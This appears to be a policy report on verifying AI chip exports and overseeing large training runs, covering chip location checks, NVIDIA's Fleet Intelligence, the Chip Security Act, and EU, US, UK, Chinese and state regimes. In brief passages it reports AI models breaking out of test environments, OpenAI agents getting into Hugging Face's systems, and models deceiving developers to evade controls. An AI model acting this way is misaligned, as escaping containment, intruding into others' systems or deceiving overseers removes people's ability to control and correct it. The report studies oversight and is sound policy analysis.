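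Satellite positioning is much more precise, but IAPS prefers timing because it is harder to fake.

### Chips that do not answer

The method cannot locate chips in transit or storage. To help fill this gap, US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers help investigate suspects, but BIS would need a great many to cover all shipments.

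Smugglers can also permanently stop a chip from communicating with the landmarks. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. A chip in Moscow would have needed at least about 33 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Mumbai, but its new owner would more likely have blocked the message.

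BIS would then know that 8,000 chips had stopped replying, but only if it already knew that they existed and who had bought them. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want a central registry that ties each chip to a location. A registry would also let BIS set a deadline for the first reply, say a month after delivery. Replica servers, like those alleged in the Super Micro case, would miss that deadline because they have no key to sign a reply.

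Even with a registry, the system depends on trusted servers and keys. A corrupt or compromised landmark could report a false time, and anyone who copied a chip's key could make another machine respond in its place. The IAPS pair still rate the method's effectiveness "high", arguing that it only has to make smuggling more expensive to be worthwhile. Feldgoise told Tavenner that timing has "serious limitations", although his team ranked it first.

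### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

A rudimentary prototype of the method already works on H100s. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that by December 2025 NVIDIA had privately demonstrated its own version, an optional software update that estimated a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA-run servers. NVIDIA planned to introduce it on Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100 and H200, and was looking at ways to support older models.

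NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software has been generally available since May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A data centre installs a small open-source program on its servers. The program reads data about the chips without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the system also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration.

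Fleet Intelligence also works with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without attestation. This is a significant gap because the H200 is the chip that BIS has been licensing for China. For these chips, NVIDIA presumably has to rely more on a program that runs on the customer's machine and that the customer might alter.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, as Megaspeed did. NVIDIA said the aim is "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Customers could use the results to show BIS inspectors which chips they have and where. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines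 attached* reports that NVIDIA also plans to inspect customers' sites itself after delivery.

The announcement came days before NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in Congress. NVIDIA gave no starting date, no penalty for refusing and no exact method for checking locations during an audit.

The software covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. Until now, customers have installed it voluntarily, and those who volunteer are less likely to be smugglers. A compulsory scheme would be more useful, but this one applies only to neoclouds. It would not cover a foreign manufacturer that buys servers for its own use, or a reseller that never switches them on.

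### Why use is harder to verify than location

A location check works because physics limits how fast a signal can travel, but no such limit separates permitted computing from forbidden computing. Training a model and answering a customer's questions both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, whether the customer is a hospital or an army. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, whose location would be the same if it were running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

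Attestation can confirm which program a server has loaded. The server calculates a short fingerprint of the program, the chip signs it, and anybody who has the fingerprint of an approved program can check that the two match. But changing a single line of code produces a different fingerprint, so this works badly for cloud customers who write and constantly revise their own software. A match also doesn't show whether the model being trained is dangerous, because that can depend on the data.

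It is much easier to measure how much computing somebody did than to find out what it was for. Operators' usage records may be enough to enforce the limit of 12 million TPP on remote access, but not the exemption for recommender systems, because BIS would have to know what the software does.

An inspector could check what a training run computed by repeating parts of it. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP could keep 10,000 H100s busy for 146 days, or about 3,500 hours, with the developer saving a copy of the model every hour. The inspector would choose some hours at random, repeat each hour's training from the saved copy with the same data, and compare the results. If the developer had misreported 5% of the hours, checking 59 randomly chosen hours would give a 95% chance of including at least one misreported hour, by the same calculation as for missing chips.

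Repeating those 59 hours would occupy all 10,000 chips for two and a half days, or 1,000 chips for nearly 25 days. The inspector would also need the developer's data and model weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Even a faithful repeat may not match the original run exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The method also tests only the runs that the developer has declared. To find a secret run, someone would have to account for all the time on all the developer's chips, including any at sites the inspector doesn't know about.

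These methods are also less mature. Avellar and Grunewald list verification methods that could be working within about a year, and only two of them concern how chips are used. One compares the customer's stated purpose with its line of business, and the other audits cloud companies' usage records. They rate the first as having low effectiveness and the second as medium. Neither method examines the computation itself, as inspectors of an international agreement on training might need to.

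### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House the same month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

The Act would require every advanced AI chip that goes abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" for verifying whether somebody has illegally diverted it. The definition is broad enough to include timing a chip's reply to a trusted landmark, periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, and "attestations" from a suitable company that all the chips are accounted for. An attestation here is a statement signed by the company and doesn't involve cryptographic keys. Rehman points out that one mechanism is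 enough and that Commerce decides which.

The Act would not necessarily put trackers on chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, has said that any chip that leaves the country "should be tagged", but Commerce could comply by accepting inventories and company statements instead. CSET's researchers advise BIS to start by accepting any method that meets their four conditions, and they found that inventory software is not secure enough. If Commerce chooses the weaker options, the Act may produce little evidence despite the extra paperwork.

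The committee gave Commerce more time than the original bill did. Huizenga's June 2026 revision kept the longer deadlines and made one duty optional.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks to BIS | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Optional |
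| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |

Huizenga's revision describes Commerce's work in more detail. The department would start studying possible mechanisms on the day the Act became law and report to Congress within 210 days. It would propose regulations within 270 days and issue the final ones within a year. If it took the full 270 days, it would have 95 days left to collect and answer comments and finish the regulations. By comparison, the comment period alone for the remote-access rule lasts two months.

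Commerce would have to consult State, Defense and Energy on the main requirement. The only duty Defense would have on its own is a yearly report on how China's missile force uses AI. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so a long-standing American cloud provider might have to do less than a new reseller in Malaysia. Exporters, designers and others who handle the chips would have to give Commerce information on request, so it could keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it.

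Commerce would not have to keep such a record, however, a weakness that Rehman rightly criticises in the March text.

The revision also contains several concessions to industry. It would not direct Commerce to require:

- a "kill switch" that could turn chips off remotely
- physical changes to the chip for location checks
- anything from a foundry such as TSMC, unless the foundry also designs the chips
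- anything for chips inside the United States.

Commerce could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. It would have to notify Congress 30 days beforehand, with figures to support the decision.

### Its status in December 2026

The committee's bill never reached a separate vote of the full House. Its supporters turned to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In July 2026 the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills were due to go into a package of amendments to the Senate's version, according to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. Senate Democrats had just voted against starting debate on that version because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee,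 according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

Negotiators then worked on a combined text. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the three chip bills. Her sources said the bills had changed very little and the text might come out within days. In early December the Act had not passed but was very likely to become law. If the President signs it before the end of the month and the one-year deadlines survive, exporters may not have to comply until December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not be required before the end of 2030.

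### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA appears to have been more optimistic in private. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with NVIDIA's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

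Fleet Intelligence has since made it hard to call the technology "infeasible", at least for new NVIDIA chips in data centres that cooperate. It is still fair to call it "untested", because NVIDIA has not published any results from chips whose owners were trying to deceive the system. Smaller chip makers may have no comparable software.

Tech Policy Press goes further and argues that real-time tracking cannot work at scale, because chips sit deep inside servers that belong to many different companies. This seems too pessimistic, because BIS does not need to track each chip in real time. One signed reply a week would be enough to show that a chip had not spent months in Shenzhen.

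Opponents also worry about lost sales. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) asked Congress to pass the defence bill without such additions to avoid harming the American chip industry. Foreign customers might well prefer chips that do not report to an American company. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could serve as back doors into secure systems, which NVIDIA denies.

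The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that timing protects privacy and does not allow government surveillance. This is a good defence of the basic method, which reveals only that a particular chip is within a certain distance of a landmark. It applies less well to Fleet Intelligence, which also sends NVIDIA data about how the chips are running, so a customer that would accept a location check might still object to sharing that data.

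The same group argues that tracking would help exports, because BIS could approve sales that it would otherwise refuse for fear of smuggling. Huizenga's revision could help with this, since it asks Commerce to recommend looser controls for chips with security mechanisms. CBO, however, expects BIS to deny more licences under the bill. Both could be right if BIS refuses more licences while the checks are new and approves more once it trusts them, though the bill does not require it to approve more.

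### Who should run the servers, keys and data

NVIDIA now runs the service and receives the data, and its chips contain the keys. This is cheap and quick because nobody else has to build anything, but BIS would depend on NVIDIA for evidence about NVIDIA's own customers. NVIDIA has a financial interest in keeping those customers, as exporters do when they carry out inspections, although it dropped Megaspeed as a customer well before Commerce listed that company.

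BIS has no such interest in the sales, but it would struggle to run a worldwide server network with the ten extra employees that CBO expects. Foreign data centres would also find a US government server harder to accept. Independent auditors could do the work instead, once BIS has a way to accredit them.

Dividing these tasks would probably be best. A chip's secret key never has to leave the chip, and anyone can check the chip's signatures with the public key. The chip maker could therefore publish the public keys and let several independent organisations run landmarks. If one of them reported a time that did not fit the others, BIS would know that something was wrong with that server or its connection. BIS would keep the registry of where each chip should be and receive only the results.

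This would cost more than leaving everything to NVIDIA, and somebody would have to pay the operators. If the chip maker paid, BIS should still choose them, as with auditors. The operators would not need to be American. The owner of a data centre in Johor might be more willing to let it respond to a server at a Malaysian university than to one at the US embassy, and the location check, which relies on the speed of light, would work equally well with either.

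## Overseeing training runs within a country

A domestic training run exports nothing, so a government body other than BIS has to find out about it, if any does. In the European Union that body is an office of the European Commission, and in China it is the internet regulator. Britain and the US federal government rely on small institutes that test models with the developer's permission, and three American states have passed their own laws.

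Most of these arrangements require much less of a developer while it trains a model than when it offers the finished model to customers. The events of summer 2026 made this look like a mistake. AI models broke out of their test environments, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) recounts, and OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. This happened during testing, with no customer involved.

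### From chips to training time

The BIS rule of November 2026 sets its threshold for remote access by Chinese companies at 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s. AI laws instead count the total operations used to train a model. We can compare the two by dividing the total operations by the number the chips actually do each second, which gives the length of the training run.

Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers, which an H100 handles at about 989 trillion operations a second, half its 8-bit speed. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s do about 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. With 758 H100s, it takes about 13 months. Using 8-bit numbers would halve both times, because FLOP, unlike TPP, doesn't adjust for the length of the numbers. A developer that switches to shorter numbers therefore reaches the legal threshold sooner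 on the same chips, without necessarily getting a better model.

The two thresholds catch different projects:

| Project | Over 12 million TPP? | Total operations | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s for 14 months | No | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 758 H100s for 6 months | Yes | 4.7 × 10^24 | No |
| 10,000 H100s for 20 days | Yes | 6.8 × 10^24 | No |
| 10,000 H100s for 60 days | Yes | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

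A chip threshold applies from the first day, whatever the chips are doing, and an official can check it by counting the chips. It suits an export agency that wants to keep capacity away from certain customers. But it would treat a data centre used only to answer users' questions the same as one used to train a new model every month. A threshold on training compute singles out the large models, including those trained slowly on few chips. Its drawback is that usually only the developer knows the total.

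### The reporting rule the United States nearly had

The United States once planned to set reporting thresholds for both training runs and computing clusters. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed Commerce to require developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second or more also had to report. That capacity equals about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, or half as many at 8-bit speed.

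BIS proposed the detailed rule in September 2024. It would have required American companies to tell BIS each quarter about any such run or cluster under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about the training, the results of safety tests and the protection of the model's weights, and the companies would have had 30 days to answer. The export agency would have overseen domestic training under the Defense Production Act, which it already used to survey defence suppliers, rather than under export law.

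That Act gave the government stronger inspection powers than anything that has replaced it. The government could inspect a company's premises and property, as well as its records, when it needed information to administer the Act, but BIS proposed only questionnaires. The penalties were weak. Wilful refusal could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and only the prison term would worry a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

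President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never issued the final rule. Since then, no federal agency has had a general right to be told that a large training run is under way.

### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The European Union comes closest to having such a right. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. A company that books 10,000 H100s for 60 days knows it will cross the threshold on about day 29, so it should notify the Commission without waiting for the run to finish. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such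 a risk.

The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties still apply if the developer releases the model under an open licence, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It now has powers to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act arranges these roughly in order of severity:

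1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or it suspects a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts. It can demand access over the internet or by other technical means, including the source code.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, refuses access or gives misleading answers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

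A developer's obligations to the AI Office depend on whether it puts its model on the European market, not on where it is based or trains the model. A laboratory that trained a model in France for its own use and never released it might therefore have fewer obligations than an American company whose chatbot Europeans can use.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used the first of these powers almost at once. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) had reported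 the requests by the 26th.

The first round had two sets of requests. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered how they secure their models against outsiders, staff and the AI itself, whether independent experts evaluate the models, and how the company monitors them after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. These companies were asked for the summaries and for an account of how they respect copyright. Most of the companies in the first round were therefore probably included because of copyright paperwork, although Arab48 describes all 30 or so as answering questions about safety.

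It is unclear whether the companies had to answer. The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a wrong or misleading answer. Mondaq describes the same arrangement for AI *systems*, the finished products built on models. For models, under the AI Act, the developer "shall supply" what the Commission asks for and can be fined for failing to. That wording probably makes the requests binding despite their title, but no court has ruled on it.

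In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, some of them from Chinese companies. The requests do not mean that any recipient has broken the law. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had sounded sterner in September, when journalists asked about OpenAI's agents: "In extreme cases, we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

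The Commission would need good evidence before it took a model away from millions of users. It is building secure test environments so that it can examine models itself, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser. It can also call on a panel of 60 scientists, and it has opened a channel for whistleblowers. For training runs, the whistleblower channel may matter most, because the Commission can't use a test environment until there is a model to test.

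### Voluntary testing in Washington and London

The American counterpart of the AI Office cannot require companies to do anything. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Like BIS, it is part of the Commerce Department, and it is housed in the department's standards laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 to let it test their models before and after release, but a company that stopped cooperating would face no penalty.

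CAISI is also weak compared with other voluntary bodies. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that this will soften the findings to suit the industry, while others hope that it will bring the centre more money and attention. Outsiders will find it hard to tell who was right, because the centre has stopped publishing its findings.

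A second federal scheme covers models based on their hacking ability. In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up secret tests of that ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on communications and protects government systems, sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating developers are asked to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert could catch the NSA's mistakes and that nobody has published the criteria for trusted partners.

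The White House finished a voluntary AI testing framework on 3 August but did not disclose it or the measures it uses (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The secrecy displeased smaller laboratories (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). There is a reasonable case for keeping hacking tests secret, since a published test would teach attackers something and let developers train models to pass it. But a company can't plan for a review if it doesn't know what triggers one. The framework also tests models shortly before release, so it would miss problems during training. For that stage, the government has issued ten voluntary practices, including notifying it of incidents (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

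Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, works in a similar way with far more money, about $80 million a year if the comparison with CAISSI is right. It is part of the government's technology department and tests models before release when developers let it. British law does not require developers to notify the institute of a training run, and the institute's staff have no right to enter a laboratory. They depend on developers' goodwill, which gives them some reason not to embarrass the companies that admit them. But a developer may well show a trusted tester things that it would never volunteer to a regulator that could fine it.

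### The accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord explicitly covers training, which many laws do not.

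The accord is not law. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties and names no agency to supervise it, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It also does not specify who the auditors should be or what they should test. The text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

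The promises became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the signatories and agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and their board committees should have met. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. They could help write the standards, but they would then be auditing rules they had helped write.

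In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators working inside a company could notice a problem during a training run, which none of the official testers can reliably do. But the company can end the arrangement, and it will presumably decide what the evaluators may see and publish.

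Breaking a public promise can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers, which might include a company that advertised an audit it never had. The FTC's chairman is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced in October. The group has 120 days to report on the risks of AI, and its reported charter includes whether laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a duty would restore a small part of what Biden's order required.

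### California, New York and Illinois

For now, binding American rules on frontier developers come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, which would take 100,000 H100s about 29 days. Developers must publish a report on each new model when they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

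That last duty is unusual because it covers models the public has never seen. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

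California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer with revenue of just over $500 million could owe about 15 times as much under the EU's 3% rule. The attorney general can seek the penalty if a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. This provision deserves copying, although it also tempts companies to promise little. The penalties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a new company with billions from investors and nothing to sell could train a 10^26-operation model and face no fine under this law.

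New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to much the same companies. Once they establish that a safety incident has happened, they will have 72 hours to report it to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois requires safety audits, which neither of the other two states originally did. California has since passed laws to vet AI auditors. This could also help the White House accord, since companies that need an auditor by the end of December could pick one that a state has approved. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would make internal risk controls and independent evaluation part of federal law.

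The transparency and reporting duties in California and New York do not give officials a general right to enter data centres. An emergency management office that receives a report about a deceptive model also needs someone who can understand the report. CAISSI could help with that if it had the staff.

### China's filing system

China regulates AI services offered to the public. Interim measures from 2023 require companies offering generative AI to people in mainland China to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This covers practically every popular chatbot. Companies apply through the administration's provincial offices, and normally can't open the service to the public until the filing is accepted.

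The assessment covers some aspects of training, but not the amount of computing used. Under technical guidance from 2024, a company has people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It also prepares thousands of test questions and keywords. Much of this work concerns political content and illegal material. The measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, so a small model with a large audience gets more attention than a huge one that its developer does not release.

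Chinese officials can require a company to explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithm works. The company must also give the officials technical help. Violations can lead to fines under China's data and cybersecurity laws or an order to suspend the service. A Chinese company that depends on a single chatbot would probably fear a suspension more than a Californian company would fear a $1 million penalty.

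### Does any government inspect training runs on site?

| Body | What triggers oversight | What officials receive | Right to enter under these rules | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 10^25 operations, or designation | Notification, incident reports, documents, model access | No, for models | 3% of turnover or €15 million; recall |
| US CAISSI | Developer's agreement | Model access | No | None |
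| UK AI Security Institute | Developer's agreement | Model access | No | None |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Public service that can influence opinion | Filing, security assessment, explanations | Inspection power, little detail on visits | Fines, suspension |
| California | 10^26 operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Risk summaries, incident reports | No | $1 million per violation |
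| New York (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Incident reports | No | $3 million for repeat violations |

There is no public sign that any government routinely sends inspectors to training runs. Secret visits are possible, particularly where a state funds the laboratory or buys its models for the military. However, several governments have powers they could use to inspect training runs.

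China has the clearest power to inspect data centres. Rules from 2018 allow the police to inspect internet companies and expressly cover data centres. At least two officers must attend and show identification, and they can enter machine rooms, question the people responsible and copy records. These inspections concern network security and illegal content, but nothing obvious would stop an officer from asking what a data centre's AI chips were being used for.

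EU product-safety law lets national authorities enter business premises without warning, and the AI Act as adopted in 2024 gave the AI Office the same powers over AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. Under that text, its officials might be able to enter a developer's office to examine a chatbot but not the model inside it. The Commission has experience with such visits from searching the offices of suspected cartels, and it can inspect very large online platforms under another law. Extending the power to models would have a limited effect, because many of the largest training runs take place in American data centres, where Commission officials have no authority.

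In the United States, officers with a warrant can search a data centre as part of a criminal case, but such searches are not routine. The embedded evaluators could become the first outsiders to regularly watch training on site, and they will not work for a government. Admitting foreign or international officers would require an agreement between states.

A visit would mainly help to check what the developer had reported. Suppose a company tells the AI Office that it trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations on 10,000 H100s, which is below the threshold. At 40% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, this would take about 26 days. If the data centre's logs show that all the chips worked on that model for 60 days, the real total is about 2 × 10^25. The AI Office can already request those logs without a visit. It would need to send an inspector only if it suspected that the logs were false, and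 the inspector could start by checking the electricity meter.

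## How other governments divide chip export control

BIS itself licenses exports, posts officers abroad and employs agents with police powers. Most other governments split this work among a trade ministry or customs service that issues the licence, foreign and defence officials who advise, customs officers who check cargo, and ordinary prosecutors. The table shows who does each job for dual-use goods in general.

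| Government | Issues the licence | Advises | Checks shipments and users | Prosecutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | International Trade Administration | Other ministries, case by case | Customs | District prosecutors |
| South Korea | Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources | Korean Security Agency of Trade and Industry | Korea Customs Service | Public prosecutors |
| Japan | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Mostly the ministry's own staff | Customs, the ministry | Public prosecutors |
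| Netherlands | Central Import and Export Office | Foreign ministry | Customs | Public Prosecution Service |
| Singapore | Singapore Customs | Other ministries, case by case | Singapore Customs, police | Attorney-General's Chambers |
| Malaysia | Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry | Other agencies, case by case | Customs, the ministry | Public prosecutor |
| United Arab Emirates | Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation | None identified | Federal and local customs | Public prosecutors |
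| Germany | Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control | Economics ministry, Foreign Office | Customs | Public prosecutors |
| United Kingdom | Export Control Joint Unit | Foreign Office, Ministry of Defence | HM Revenue and Customs, Border Force | Crown Prosecution Service |
| China | Ministry of Commerce | Other ministries, the military | Customs, the ministry | Procuratorates |

A government can only license and check what its own law controls. Most other governments' laws on AI chips cover less than the American rules, so a shipment that needs an American licence may not need one from the country it leaves.

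### Taiwan

Taiwan's International Trade Administration, part of the economics ministry, licenses exports of "strategic high-tech commodities". Its list of controlled goods largely follows the European Union's, because Taiwan does not belong to the international groups that draft such lists. The agency also keeps a list of foreign companies that Taiwanese exporters may not supply without a permit, to which it added Huawei and the Chinese chip maker SMIC in June 2025.

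In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over illegal exports of servers containing NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell chip, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). The group allegedly got 74 servers into China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. One defendant was an NVIDIA manager, and two had worked for Super Micro. This was Taiwan's first known crackdown on AI chip smuggling, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*.

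Companies seem to have been responsible for most of the checking. The prosecutors' document refers to a requirement to visit any customer that buys more than eight high-end AI servers, and the seller's own staff make these visits. The batch that went through Japan was exactly eight servers, so it would not have required a visit if it was a single order. The larger batches should have led to visits unless the buyers split them into smaller orders. Even a visit might not have helped, because the prosecutors allege that the NVIDIA manager authorised the release of the chips.

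Prosecutors are seeking five years in prison for the defendant for forgery and breach of trust. These are ordinary crimes that concern false documents and disloyalty to an employer, so the court may not have to decide, at least for these two charges, whether Taiwanese export law controlled the servers.

### Memory from South Korea, machines from Japan and the Netherlands

South Korea matters mainly because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The trade ministry licenses exports, and a public body, the Korean Security Agency of Trade and Industry, helps determine whether an item is on the control list. Since December 2024, BIS has also claimed control over such memory when foreign firms make it with American technology, so a Korean shipment to China can need permission from both the South Korean and US governments.

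Japan and the Netherlands supply machines that are essential for making advanced chips. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issues the country's export licences. The cabinet decides which goods to list, and ministerial orders set the technical details, according to METI's *Update on Japan’s Export Controls* (2025). Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained*, finds that Japan tightened its controls four times in under three years, starting with 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023.

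One of the later changes covers finished chips. Since October 2025, exporters of integrated circuits that are not on the list have needed a licence if they see a significant risk that the chips will be used to develop conventional weapons, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). METI can also order an exporter to apply for a licence, and can now do so even for sales to 27 trusted countries. But the exporter usually judges the risk first, and a sale to a Chinese internet company that wants to train a chatbot would not obviously raise that concern. BIS would require a licence for the same chips whatever the customer planned to do with them.

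Japanese police investigate suspected violations, and they do not always agree with METI about what the list covers. In 2020 Tokyo police arrested the president and two other senior figures of Ohkawara Kakohki, a machinery maker, for exporting spray dryers to China without a licence. Prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2025 the Tokyo High Court held that the arrests and charges were illegal, partly because the police had read METI's rule unreasonably. An agency that both licenses and investigates, like BIS, is less likely to have this dispute, but it may also have fewer people to point out when it misreads its own rules.

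Dutch exporters apply for licences to the Central Import and Export Office, which belongs to the customs service but acts for the foreign ministry. The most important exporter is ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Since September 2023 ASML has also needed licences to export the best of its older deep ultraviolet machines. A year later the Dutch government extended this requirement to two models that had until then needed American permission. The Dutch government took over the decision on those two models from the American government, but this did not necessarily change what China could buy.

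These machines are also much easier to track than chips. ASML sells a few hundred a year, each about the size of a bus, and its own engineers service them. A customer that moved one to another company would soon need those engineers to service it.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

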